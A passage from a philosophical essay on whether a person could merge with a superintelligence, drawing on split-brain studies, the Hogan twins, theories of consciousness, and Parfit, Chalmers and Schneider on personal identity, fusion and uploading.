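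Joe may have known the digit all along and used the game to find the word for it, even though the game looks like two people talking. Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave much like anyone else and report feeling unchanged, although nobody has studied their everyday behaviour systematically. If a silent second person had been living in the right hemisphere for years, that person would probably have made themselves known.

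Later experiments also found more unity than the early ones. Most patients can't tell whether two shapes match if one appears on each side. But they can tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other look like a single moving dot. Wherever something appears in the visual field, they can also report that it appeared and where, either in speech or with either hand. So a patient who said he saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that he couldn't identify what was there.

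Pinto and colleagues challenged the two-minds view most directly in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans had confirmed a complete cut. Neither could compare stimuli across the two halves of the visual field. On the two-minds view, each hand should also respond only to what its own hemisphere sees, but this did not always hold. In one set of tasks, a patient matched pictures to samples better when they appeared on the left, and pictures to words better when they appeared on the right, whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent. De Haan and colleagues compare this to one person watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

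Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that two agents could produce the same results by passing each other cues. One hemisphere might move the eyes or tense a facial muscle very slightly, and the other might learn what the movement meant. If a picture can appear in one of four places, a glance towards the correct corner is enough. The patients had many years after surgery to develop such habits. The hemispheres also remain connected below the cortex, and each may have some control over the arm on its own side. These explanations could all be true, and none of them settles how many conscious subjects there are.

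A later study of DDC, one of the two patients Pinto and colleagues had tested, suggests the answer might depend on the task. In *Visual integration across fixation*, he judged whether two shapes were the same, with both on one side of his visual field or one on each side. His processing seemed split when it was automatic but unified when the task forced him to think deliberately. This fits one conscious subject whose unconscious processing is divided, though slow deliberation would also give two subjects more time to exchange cues.

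De Haan and colleagues suggest a better test. Researchers would ask the patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining, for example, a particular movement. A scanner would then read each hemisphere's choice separately, before the patient could speak or move a hand. Two independent agents should agree about a quarter of the time. Consistent agreement would suggest one agent, but only weakly, because two hemispheres with the same past might like the same options. Frequent disagreement would be stronger evidence of two agents. Pinto and Volz, who had argued opposite sides, were among the paper's twelve authors, who all agreed that the existing evidence can't settle the matter.

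If Pinto and colleagues are right, a single subject can persist with very little communication between its parts, whereas on Volz and Gazzaniga's view, two subjects can cooperate so smoothly that their friends take them for one person. On either view, smooth cooperation between Hanne and a machine would be weak evidence that they had become one subject.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A thin band of tissue appears to connect their thalami, which relay signals from most of the senses. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes five days with them when they were four. Each could sometimes name a toy that only her sister could see, or point without looking to the place where someone was touching her sister. Their neurologist handed Tatiana a stuffed turkey out of Krista's sight and asked Krista what it was.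 After a pause, Krista guessed that it was a robin.

*A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) reports that in later documentaries, with her own eyes covered, Tatiana could describe what was in front of either of Krista's eyes. Krista could do the same for one of Tatiana's eyes. According to one film, scans showed that each girl's brain handled signals from three of her own limbs and one of her sister's. The girls also said they talked to each other in their heads, and their mother had never seen one happy without the other.

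Krista and Tatiana nevertheless had separate wills. Dominus watched Krista try to push a chicken finger into Tatiana's mouth. Tatiana hated it and wailed to be left alone. They fought over clothes, and on a morning when they agreed to wear different sweatshirts, each announced, "I am just me." They also had different temperaments, and one could sleep while the other was awake.

There is little published evidence for all this. When the twins were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's eyes. Krista's brain responded strongly, apparently in the region that processes vision, and the test also worked with the roles reversed. The neurosurgeon never published the results, and scalp recordings are poor at showing which part of a brain is active. As of 2020, Cochrane had found no thorough first-hand report in the academic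 literature, and he warns that television producers choose the most entertaining incidents. Accounts of the twins conflict even on simple details. Dominus reports that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, while Cochrane reports the opposite.

Some of the successes could also have an ordinary explanation. David Carmel, a neuroscientist, suggested to Dominus that one girl might feel her sister's tiny movements and guess what her sister is seeing. This might explain why Krista said "robin" for a turkey. Cochrane proposes a test that would be harder to pass this way, in which the twins silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. A pair that couldn't communicate would rarely match, and small movements would be a clumsy way to convey one number out of a thousand.

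### One headache or two

If the bridge does carry sensations, then when both girls cry out with a headache, there might be one subject with two bodies, two subjects sharing a single pain, or two subjects with a pain each. Cochrane considers the first unlikely, mainly because each girl believes she controls movements that the other does not. He admits that the girls' different personalities don't rule out a single subject, since people with dissociative identity disorder arguably have several personalities within one stream of experience. He credits the philosopher Roelofs with arguing that the number of persons and the number of consciousnesses need not match.

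The remaining dispute is whether the girls share a single experience or each have their own copy. The neurosurgeon favours copying. He thinks that a signal reaches one girl's thalamus and then divides, so that each girl's cortex builds its own experience from it. In Cochrane's alternative, one pain belongs to both girls, although each also has experiences that her sister lacks. Two people can share part of an experience even if the whole differs between them. If both girls heard the note D, one with an F sharp and the other with an F natural, one would hear a major third and the other a minor third, but the D could still be a single experience common to both.

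No practical test can distinguish sharing from copying. If the girls describe a pain in identical words, the bridge may have copied it accurately. If one minds the pain and the other doesn't, they may have different attitudes to the same pain. After Tatiana hurt her buttock in a sledging accident, Krista said that she had felt it but that it hadn't hurt her, which is consistent with either one shared pain or two separate ones. In principle, researchers could show that there are two pains by changing one girl's pain without changing the other's. But this would require far finer control over brain activity than neuroscience has, and doing it to the twins would be intolerable.

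Cochrane therefore argues from how brains work in general. Neuroscientists have found no single place where all experience comes together. He infers that each part of an experience occurs where the brain processes it. The experience of colour, for example, occurs where the brain distinguishes colours. A second copy elsewhere would be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse what already exists. When something hurts Krista's arm, her nerves and thalamus do the early processing, and Tatiana's brain draws on that same processing. If part of the pain occurs there, both girls share that part. Later stages, such as working out exactly where the pain is and what to do about it, may still be separate.

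Other philosophers think nothing becomes conscious so early. Jesse Prinz requires processing beyond the thalamus, and Tim Bayne thinks the brain makes an experience conscious as a whole. Cochrane answers that a wider process may be needed to make a pain conscious without containing the pain, much as a lamp lights a picture that hangs elsewhere. His answer assumes that the felt quality is part of the content. Anyone who thinks that feeling a pain just is the wider process will still count two pains, because the girls don't share that process. The twins therefore make sharing more plausible but don't prove it.

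Sharing would also break a rule that seems obvious within one mind. If Hanne feels grief together with a headache, and the headache together with boredom, she should feel the grief together with the boredom. But if she and her brother share only the headache, she feels it with her grief and he feels it with his boredom, and neither of them feels the grief and the boredom together. Sharing could therefore leave two subjects with overlapping experiences, and Hanne could keep her father's words private while feeling some of what her brother feels.

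In *Mindmelding*, the philosopher William Hirstein imagines branching the fibres that run from one person's temporal lobes and connecting the branches, fibre to fibre, to another person's prefrontal lobes. The second person would then experience what the first person's brain represents, so the two could share more than pain. Hirstein places the self that reflects on experience in the frontal areas, so each person would keep her own. In an article for Oxford University Press, he describes the outcome as two people sharing a single conscious state.

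The objection to Cochrane applies here too, because the same signals might produce two different experiences once they interact with two different prefrontal systems. Hirstein's proposal also relies on connecting matching parts of two human brains, and a superintelligence may have no part that matches a temporal lobe.

### When two subjects would become one

*When Two Become One*, a paper on brain-to-brain interfaces, defines a mind merger as several distinct minds combining into a unified one. By that definition, twins who share a headache have not merged. Cochrane's argument suggests that they would merge into a single consciousness if each could consciously draw on all the processing in the other's brain. They could approach this point gradually, one kind of experience at a time.

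Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, predicts a much more abrupt change. It ties consciousness to phi, a measure of how strongly a system integrates information. On this theory, when several possible systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. A healthy brain normally has a higher phi than any of its parts, so it contains one subject rather than one for each part.

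Nobody has measured phi for a whole human brain, but invented numbers can show how the rule would work. Suppose Hanne's brain and her brother's each have a phi of 100, which stays constant as engineers link them. At first, the linked pair has a phi of 40. Each brain scores higher than the pair, so Hanne and her brother are two subjects. More connections raise the pair's phi to 99. The siblings may now know a lot about each other's thoughts, but they remain two subjects. A few more connections raise the pair's phi to 101. The pair is now the most integrated system, so one new subject replaces the two, though an onlooker might notice no difference.

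Linking Hanne to a machine with a much higher phi would produce a different result. If the machine scored 5,000 by itself and the two together scored 4,000, the joint system would score forty times as much as Hanne but would not be conscious, because the machine alone would score higher. With the joint system ruled out, no higher-scoring system would include Hanne, so she would remain a subject too. The more integrated the superintelligence was on its own, the tighter the link would have to be before it absorbed her experience.

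It is hard to believe that such a small change in wiring could end two subjects. The theory's supporters could reply that water also freezes at a particular temperature, but a new subject is harder to recognise than ice. The split-brain evidence is a more serious problem for the theory. De Haan and colleagues explain that each hemisphere of a split brain integrates far more information internally than it exchanges with the other. The theory therefore implies that there are two subjects, and firm evidence of only one would count heavily against it.

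According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it through a central workspace, mainly in the frontal regions. Each hemisphere has its own frontal hub, so this theory also seems to favour two subjects in a split brain. If the brother's weariness with the orchard is broadcast in Hanne's workspace and separately in his own, there are two experiences, however fast the link. If everything in both brains competes for a single broadcast, there is probably one subject. The exocortex that Sotala and Valpola describe comes close to this, because the brain and device jointly select one thing at a time.

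The theory is less clear about cases in between, such as two workspaces that repeat almost everything to each other. The idea of broadcasting isn't enough to determine whether they would count as one workspace or two. Cochrane has a deeper objection, that an account of how people use and report their experiences leaves out what the experiences feel like, which is what two people would have to share.

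According to recurrent processing theory, experience doesn't depend on attention or report. Its supporters point out that people with intact brains track moving objects separately in each hemisphere, yet see them all in a single scene. Information might therefore belong to one subject even if the brain never integrates it, and a split-brain patient could still be one person who has trouble reporting what she sees. But if unity doesn't require integration, it's unclear why Hanne and her brother are two subjects before anyone links them. The theory's supporters would need some other account of what separates one mind from another, and what a link could do would depend on that account.

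### A mind above its members

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks that joined minds could each stay conscious while also forming a larger conscious mind, unlike the cases so far, in which subjects either remain separate or are replaced by one. *Mindplexes* defines a mindplex as a group of intelligent systems, each with its own consciousness and control over itself, that together form another system with its own consciousness and control. Neither level dominates the other, whereas in a healthy human mind the whole dominates its parts, and in a human society the individuals do most of the thinking.

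In 2003, Goertzel used his own AI system, Novamente, which was then about a quarter built, to explain how a mindplex might form. Copies of Novamente could exchange pieces of their minds without turning them into sentences. But a thought gets much of its meaning from its connections to other thoughts, so sending one exactly would mean sending nearly the whole mind. Goertzel proposed a shared vocabulary stored on a central server. To call a harvest "poor", a system could use the server's definition or build its own from other shared concepts. It would stop explaining once the shared meanings were close enough.

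Goertzel then proposed giving the server a mind of its own, with feelings and goals. Its contents would be a kind of average of the members' thoughts, and it would influence them through the language they had learned to think in. He insisted that the members would stay free, though the server would continually nudge their thoughts. He expected that people could join in a similar way once interfaces let them send thoughts directly to computers. *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence* (Montes and Goertzel, 2020) still describes individuals and a global brain that are conscious at the same time.

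The server doesn't obviously create a collective consciousness. It would know what its members had in common and influence them all, but a popular newspaper editor does the same with readers and is still one more person. A thousand systems and a conscious server might likewise be a thousand and one separate minds. For the group itself to be conscious, the members' own activity would have to make up its experience, and Goertzel doesn't show how the vocabulary would cause this. Under integrated information theory, overlapping systems can't all be conscious, which also rules out his result if the group contains its members.

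Other theorists allow several levels of experience in one place. *Hierarchical consciousness* describes a driver who daydreams about philosophy, switches her attention to finding the right street, and later discovers that new philosophical ideas have formed in the meantime. In this model, separate "observer windows" had handled the driving and the daydreaming all along. The example is weak evidence for several experiences at once, since the ideas could have formed unconsciously. But if the model is right, Hanne's experience of a pear could continue inside a larger mind that also had experiences of its own.

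The number of subjects may not always be a whole number. De Haan and colleagues mention philosophers who have suggested that a split-brain patient could have something like one and a half points of view. If so, two merging subjects could pass through fractions between two and one before becoming a single subject. Imagination may be a poor guide to whether this is possible. Having half a point of view is very hard to imagine, but nobody can imagine having two separate streams of experience either, and many philosophers accept that a split brain might have them. The larger difficulty is saying how a fraction of a subject would differ from a whole subject with fewer or fainter experiences.

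### If the machine feels nothing

Most of these possibilities assume that both sides are conscious, but a superintelligence might not be. Pearce doubts that digital computers could support a unified mind, and thinks that one arising from software would be as inexplicable as the population of China suddenly becoming a single subject. He acknowledges that most AI researchers expect programs could do whatever minds do. Schwitzgebel (2023) notes in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* that even the prominent sceptics John Searle and Roger Penrose allow that machines of a very different design might be conscious.

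If the machine isn't conscious and the connection is loose, Hanne would be the only subject of experience. The machine's work would resemble the unconscious processing in her own brain, which also produces words and memories without her being aware of how. Her experience would remain hers, though it might become a smaller part of the joint thinking.

Tighter connections are less straightforward. Cochrane holds that each part of an experience occurs where it is processed. If hardware that could not support experience took over recognising pears from Hanne's brain, she might know that a pear was in front of her without seeing its colour. She would still give the right answers, so other people would notice nothing. After years of such replacements, a merged person might speak as warmly as ever about her orchard while feeling very little.

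Under integrated information theory, by contrast, a part of a conscious subject doesn't have to be conscious by itself. Suppose Hanne's brain has a phi of 100 and a device has a phi of zero, meaning it has no experience of its own. If the two together have a phi of 90, Hanne alone is the subject. If they have a phi of 105, the subject includes the device, just as it now includes individual neurons. Workspace theorists might also accept an artificial component if it took part in the broadcast in the right way. So on some theories, a machine that felt nothing on its own could still help to end Hanne as a separate subject.

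Absorption might therefore leave no subject of experience at all, a possibility that neither side of the split-brain debate has to consider. This could happen if the common memory, goals and decisions all ran on hardware that could not support experience. The merged system could still claim to have feelings, because it would have learned from people how to talk about them.

### Counting claims and votes

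Governments, doctors and courts would have to decide how to treat merged people before anyone knew which theory was right. Schwitzgebel argues that an AI with no experience falls far short of being a person, while one with a fully human range of experience is a person. If he is right, the number of subjects matters a great deal. The theories give very different numbers for the same arrangement, such as ten people connected to a machine that isn't conscious by itself.

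| View | Subjects in the group |
|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Ten, until the whole becomes more integrated than any of its parts, then one |
| Global workspace theory | Ten if each person keeps a separate workspace, one if everything passes through a common one |
| Sharing, as Cochrane describes it | Ten who have some experiences in common, or one if everybody can draw on everything |
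| Mindplex, as Goertzel defines it | Eleven if the group as a whole is also conscious |
| Partial subjects | Possibly a number between one and ten |

Claims to relief from pain depend most directly on the number of subjects. If the Hogan twins share one headache instead of each having their own, there is one pain rather than two, but it is still bad for two people, and treating it would help both. Sharing an experience therefore doesn't reduce the number of people with a claim to relief. Only the loss of a subject would, and that might happen without any outward sign if the minds crossed an integration threshold.

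Votes are more complicated, because an election is supposed to count separate judgements as well as protect people who can suffer. Ten people might keep ten separate streams of experience while the group formed all their opinions. They would have ten claims not to suffer, but ten votes would count one opinion ten times, and a single vote would leave nine of them without one. Conversely, one subject might contain several competing sets of opinions, as a divided person does now.

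Schwitzgebel imagines an AI that is one individual on Monday, splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and recombines on Wednesday with the memories of all of them. If every copy gets a vote, the AI can gain votes by splitting just before an election. If the copies must share one vote, any that want to keep living separately lose almost all their influence and may have to rejoin the others to regain it. He writes that for a copy with its own life, rejoining might resemble a death sentence. People who merged would raise the reverse problem. If each subject gets one vote, ten people who became one subject would lose nine votes, so they would have a reason to insist that they were still ten.

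One response is to weight votes by how likely each answer is. Schwitzgebel considers giving 15% of a vote to an AI that has a 15% chance of being a person. By the same method, a merged group with a 60% chance of being ten subjects and a 40% chance of being one would get 6.4 votes. That total is wrong in either case, since ten people would each lose more than a third of a vote and one person would have more than six votes. Schwitzgebel rejects the compromise for AI systems on similar grounds, because it denies equal rights to any that are persons and gives influence to any that are not.

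He and Mara Garza have suggested avoiding the problem by not building AI systems whose moral status is unclear. He concedes that this could rule out some of the most advanced projects for a long time. A similar rule for merging would forbid links tight enough to make the number of subjects uncertain, but would let Hanne consult a machine or use a private extension. The case for caution is in one way stronger here than with a new AI, because the ten people are undoubtedly ten persons with full rights before they connect, and a mistake could deprive them of those rights.

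## Whether the person who enters a merger survives it

Suppose Hanne joins a superintelligence on Monday, and on Tuesday a conscious being remembers her childhood and answers to her name. People could agree that this being is a single subject of experience and still disagree about whether it is Hanne. They would be disagreeing about numerical identity, which means being one and the same person, rather than qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the example in *The unimportance of identity* of a man who expects to be a different person after his wedding. The man may change qualitatively, but he survives the wedding as numerically the same person.

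### What the main theories imply

Psychological continuity theories hold that a person survives as long as overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link her to her earlier self. According to brain-based materialism, a person is her living body and brain, and her thinking cannot move to anything else. Patternism, a version of the psychological view, treats the mind as a kind of program, so a person survives as long as her pattern does, whatever it runs on. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider quotes Kurzweil comparing himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. On the no-self view, there are experiences but no lasting person who has them, so nobody survives from one day to the next even without a merger.

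Philosophers are far from agreeing on any of these. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological one, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact, as it would be if each person had a soul.

| Account | Private extension | Gradual replacement of the brain | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
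| Psychological continuity | Hanne survives, perhaps with stronger links to her past | She survives if each stage is continuous with the last | Her chain of memories leads into the whole, but other people's chains may too |
| Brain-based materialism | She survives if her brain stays intact | She dies at some point | She survives only if her living brain remains part of the system |
| Patternism | She survives if the additions leave her pattern intact | She survives | She survives only if her pattern still runs somewhere in the whole |
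| No-self view | There is no lasting person to survive | The same | The same |

A looser connection can be more dangerous than a tighter one. If brain-based materialism is true, Hanne could survive absorption as a living brain that no longer decides anything, but a private extension that replaced too much of her brain tissue could kill her. Under patternism, she might not survive absorption even if the whole kept all her memories, because the pattern Schneider describes also includes a person's reasoning and attention.

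A private extension might even strengthen Hanne's identity. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, give the example of a woman with Alzheimer's disease who uses a device to recall her past. On a psychological theory, the device preserves links to her earlier self that she would otherwise lose. They are less sure about narrative theories, which the philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd defend. On these theories, a person also has to hold her life together as a story. Some people already wear cameras that take pictures throughout the day, which are edited into a visual record of their lives. If Hanne's extension chose which of her memories mattered, her story would be closer to biography than autobiography. This would threaten her identity only if she has to compose the story herself, and Turner and Schneider leave open whether she does.

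### The problem of copies

Some mergers might work by copying. Engineers could scan Hanne's brain, and the superintelligence could run the copy as part of itself. Patternism implies that Hanne would then be inside the machine.

Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to argue against patternism. Its hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android body. He expects to wake up as the android, but when the scan ends he is still in the scanner and still ill, while the android begins a new life. Both have Jake's pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake. But they are in different places and have different futures, so they can't be one person. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern is not enough to make someone a particular person.

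Patternists could require that a survivor have both the person's pattern and an unbroken path through space and time, as people normally do. The man who climbs out of the scanner continues Jake's path, so he would be Jake and the android would be a copy. Schneider points out that this requirement would also rule out surviving by any kind of uploading, and that possibility is why many patternists liked the theory. It would rule out surviving a merger by copying too, though perhaps not a merger in which Hanne's own brain stayed connected to the machine and changed slowly.

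Turner and Schneider also object to the idea that a person is software. They argue that a program is an abstract object, like an equation, whereas minds exist at particular times and make things happen. A patternist could reply that a person is a running program, which also exists at a particular time and makes things happen. However, two computers running the same program contain two running programs, so this reply raises the problem of copies again.

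Chalmers asks whether destroying the original would help a person survive uploading. He imagines a man called Dave who is uploaded without being harmed, leaving a biological BioDave and a digital DigiDave. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave Dave. Closest-continuer theories allow this because they hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. Dave would survive as BioDave if both existed, and as DigiDave if BioDave died. But then Dave's survival as DigiDave would depend on what happened to someone else. Chalmers thinks believers in uploading would do better to treat the case as a division in which Dave survives as both without being identical to either.

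### Replacing a brain piece by piece

A gradual merger would avoid the moment of copying. Sotala and Valpola suggest that as a brain aged, an exocortex could take over its functions until the person existed entirely in the device.

Chalmers argues that people could survive having their brains gradually replaced. In his example, a silicon circuit replaces 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months, and each circuit does exactly what the old tissue did. After the first month, the patient is surely still Dave. If each month's patient is the same person as the previous month's, the patient after 100 months is Dave as well. The replacements could be as small as a single neuron, so a critic who insists that one of them killed Dave would have to accept that replacing one neuron can kill a person. That critic should also worry about the neurons that die in everyday life.

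The critic might instead say that Dave died gradually. Chalmers doubts this, because the normal turnover of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone. He also argues that if Dave's stream of consciousness never broke, that would be a very strong reason to think he survived. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and he considers it the safest kind.

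Schneider fears that people who merge would not survive. She told Horgan that if the mind depends on a working brain, a person who replaces too much of hers with microchips will at some point kill herself. Schneider calls this "brain drain". She doesn't say where that point is, but this is not a serious weakness, since men go bald even though nobody can say which lost hair makes them bald. It is harder to explain why the chips would kill Dave when ordinary turnover doesn't. A defender of the brain view could say that living tissue renews itself as part of one organism, whereas chips replace that organism with something else. Chalmers would ask why that should matter if the chips do the same work, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

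Experiments are unlikely to settle the question. Schneider proposed a "chip test" for consciousness, in which surgeons replace tissue in a part of the brain that supports experience with a chip, and doctors ask the patient whether any experience is missing. This might expose a faulty chip, but Chalmers's circuits would produce the same reports whether or not the patient still felt anything. Turner and Schneider expect identity to be even harder to test, because a copy would believe it was the original.

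Turner and Schneider suggest adding to the brain without replacing any of it. An AI device could supplement healthy tissue, and biological treatments could keep that tissue alive for longer. Hanne would keep her brain, in case the brain view is true, and her memories, in case a psychological view is. This advice is sensible because she doesn't need to know which theory is right. But not every addition would be safe, as they acknowledge. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who has a chip implanted to improve her working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps adding more. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks.

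Chalmers's example doesn't answer her question, because Dave's circuits only copied what his neurons had done, whereas people would connect to a superintelligence to think differently. Chalmers believes that someone could survive even a complete overhaul of their thinking if each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. But if Hanne lost 1% of her remaining original memories, aims and traits each month, she would have about 37% of them left after 100 months and 9% after twenty years, although no single month would have changed her much.

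In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes connectedness, the direct psychological links between two times, from continuity, an unbroken chain of such links. He imagines people who reproduce by dividing in two, like amoebae. The first, Eve, has strong direct links to her immediate successors. The fiftieth in line, Quinquagesima, is joined to Eve by an unbroken chain but may have none of her distinctive memories, aims or traits.

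Parfit thinks that direct psychological connections, such as memories, matter as well as the continuity that overlapping chains of them provide. Suppose a man learns that in two days he will remember only the events of tomorrow. Overlapping memories would still link each day to the next, but most people would deeply regret losing the rest of their past. A slow merger could therefore preserve continuity, and with it the person's identity on some theories, while removing much of what the person wanted to keep.

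### When two people become one

Hanne might also fuse with another person. In Parfit's example of fusion, two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and the one person who wakes up seems to remember both lives. Parfit calls these apparent memories quasi-memories. They depend on past experiences just as ordinary memories do, but they don't imply that the person who remembers an experience is the one who had it. If Hanne fused with her brother, the resulting person could remember the same family quarrel from both sides.

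A person who enters a merger could keep every memory but not every taste and aim. Parfit assumes that compatible tastes and aims would coexist. If one man intends to visit Venice and the other Padua, the resulting man will intend to visit both. Incompatible traits would cancel out if they were equally strong. If they were not, the stronger would survive in a weaker form. A Socialist who loves Wagner and a Conservative who hates him would become "a tone-deaf floating voter". Real minds may be less orderly. Sotala and Valpola note that people already have contradictory preferences, and that joining two minds could create preferences neither had before.

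They call the two people in their own example Albert and Bob, and the result of the merger "Albob". Albob can't be identical to both, because Albert and Bob would then be identical to each other, yet they began as two people. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) proposed a condition that avoids this contradiction. An earlier and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and neither has a rival, meaning another person alive at the same time who is also continuous with the person at the other end. Bob is Albert's rival because he, too, is continuous with Albob, so Albert doesn't meet the condition.

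Parfit offered this as only one way to qualify as the same person. Some theories strictly require that there be no rivals, and Sotala and Valpola explain that under these theories Albob might be a new person, and Albert and Bob might no longer exist. Other theories drop the requirement and allow Albob to be both Albert and Bob. In any case, Albob would probably feel like both, because he would remember doing what each of them had done.

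The philosopher Pruss (2018) considers two other possibilities for what happens when Albert and Bob fuse. One is that only one of them continues and nobody can know which. Identity would then depend on something deeper than memory, brain and body, which would undermine the theories that explain it in those terms. The other possibility is that Albert and Bob had been a single person all along, in two places. Pruss finds this absurd, because the number of people alive today would then depend on whether some of them fuse in the future.

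Albert and Bob could both survive their fusion, without ever having been the same person, if a person is a whole life stretched out in time. Two lives could then share a section, as two roads can share a bridge. The philosopher David Lewis defends this approach in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) as a way to reconcile Parfit's views with common sense. Albert's life and Bob's would begin separately and share every stage after the fusion. The drawback is that Albob looks like one person but counts as two, and when he says "I", he speaks for both.

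Courts would also have to decide whether the original person survives. Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing someone to fuse would be murder, and whether Albob, the person formed by fusing Albert and Bob, would have to honour the contracts the two men had signed. If both men survive in him, he presumably owes what each of them owed, but if he is a new person, he may owe nothing unless the law treats him as their heir.

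### One millionth of a larger mind

Albert and Bob fuse as equals, but Hanne and a superintelligence would not. Suppose all her memories and traits survive inside a mind a million times larger than hers. If her original mind counts as 1 unit, two fractions describe the result:

- The share of Hanne that the new mind keeps is 1 ÷ 1, or 100%.
- The share of the new mind that comes from Hanne is 1 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0001%.

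Under psychological theories, survival depends on the first figure, which is how much of the earlier person remains in the later one, whatever else the later mind contains. By this measure, Hanne survives the merger better than she would survive forty years of ordinary aging, during which she would lose many memories and some of her aims.

Hanne fails Parfit's condition about rivals if the superintelligence was already a person before the merger, because it is then her rival. If it was never a person, she has no rival, so the whole merged mind is Hanne, provided that it counts as a person at all. Under brain-based materialism, neither figure matters, and her survival depends only on what happened to her brain.

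The intuition that Hanne is gone comes from the second figure. It is hard to believe that a being with a million times as many thoughts as Hanne is just a larger Hanne. Patternism can support the intuition, because such a large mind would probably reason and pay attention differently from her. Narrative theories support it more directly, because a life story emphasizes the most important memories. The week before her father died is a turning point in Hanne's life, but it would be one of 2.6 billion weeks in a mind that held the memories of a million people who had each lived fifty years.

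The second figure is a poor test of survival, though, because in ordinary life a small share does no harm. A woman of eighty has lived eight times as long as she had at ten, and most of her memories came later, but nobody concludes from this that the girl died. A factor of a million is far larger than eight, but Hanne could reach it in modest steps. If her mind doubled in size every year and lost nothing, it would be 1,048,576 times its original size after twenty years. Anyone who thinks that the final mind is not Hanne must either say which doubling killed her or hold that she died gradually even though all her memories and traits remained.

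It may be a better guide to what happens to her character, because traits have to influence what someone does. Suppose Hanne's wish to keep the orchard has a strength of 1, and the rest of the mind wants to sell it with a strength of 1,000,000. Parfit's rule for incompatible traits would leave a wish to sell with a strength of 999,999. This barely changes the superintelligence but eliminates Hanne's wish. Her traits can therefore survive in full only if the larger mind protects them from whatever would cancel them out.

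Her memories could also stop mattering without being lost. Suppose she used to recall 1,000 things from her past every day, and her memories are now one millionth of what the larger mind knows. If that mind also recalled 1,000 things a day, drawn evenly from everything it knew, one of her memories would come up about every three years, and her past would have almost no influence on anything. If it recalled a million times as many, her memories would come up 1,000 times a day, as before.

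Her character also depends on how her traits work together. Hanne is stubborn, she knows pears, and she keeps her father's secret, and each of these affects how she acts on the others. If they still worked together whenever the larger mind dealt with her orchard or her friends, those friends might recognise her. If the mind used her stubbornness to negotiate shipping contracts and her memories of frost to forecast the weather, both would still be in use, but nobody would recognise Hanne. A distinctive character can therefore survive inside a much larger mind, but probably only in a part of it where the person's traits are not diluted. A merger that preserved such a part would resemble a permanent link with private levels more than absorption.

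### Whether survival is what matters

All of this assumes that Hanne should care whether the later being is her. Parfit claims that identity is not what matters in survival, and his main argument concerns division, the opposite of fusion. Uzquiano's *What Matters in Survival* describes the case, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into the body of one of his brothers. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If only one transplant had succeeded, he would have survived. He can't be identical to both people, and neither has a better claim to be him, which suggests that he does not survive. But Uzquiano asks, "How does twice the success lead to a failure?" Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though he is neither of them.

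Parfit also uses fusion to argue that what matters in survival can come in degrees. He thinks Albob, the person who results when Albert and Bob fuse, is best described as neither of them, but he denies that they should therefore regard fusion as equivalent to death. The fusion's value to Albert depends on how closely connected he is to Albob and how much he values Albob's features. Losing some connections can even be an improvement. Parfit imagines hypnosis ridding him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched life. But fusion would be close to death for someone who found meaning only in socialism and Wagner and fused with his opposite. *Personal Identity* compares choosing a fusion partner to choosing a spouse and suggests a "trial fusion" to check that the two are compatible.

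Many people will feel that Parfit has left out what matters most, whether they will be there. Jake gets little comfort from knowing that the android is healthy. Parfit (1987) admits that if he were about to be replaced by a replica, he would find his own view hard to believe, and would find it far easier to believe that his prospects were nearly as bad as ordinary death. He attributes such reactions to a belief in a deep further fact about identity, which he thinks does not exist. That belief may explain the fear, but people who accept a further fact, or who think they are their brains, will say the fear is justified.

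Lewis offers a less drastic answer. If lives can share stages, the man whose brain the surgeons divided was two people all along, and both survive. Identity and what matters in survival are then always preserved together, so the example gives no reason to stop caring about identity. Parfit replied that Lewis had to misrepresent the ordinary desire to survive, and absorption makes this complaint easier to understand. On Lewis's view, a million people could all survive as one mind, because their lives would share the same later stages. But when Hanne hopes to survive, she probably wants more than a future she shares equally with 999,999 others.

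The most troubling reply to Parfit is that if he is right that no deep fact makes a future person Hanne, she may have no special reason to care about anyone's future, including her own without a merger. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. Hanne may be distressed to learn that her brother will soon be in pain, but she doesn't anticipate his pain as she would her own, and perhaps only the deep fact Parfit denies could justify anticipating pain in that way. Parfit knows of no argument that proves or refutes the Extreme Claim. So his view that merging is nearly as good as ordinary survival can reassure Hanne only if ordinary survival is as good as she thought.

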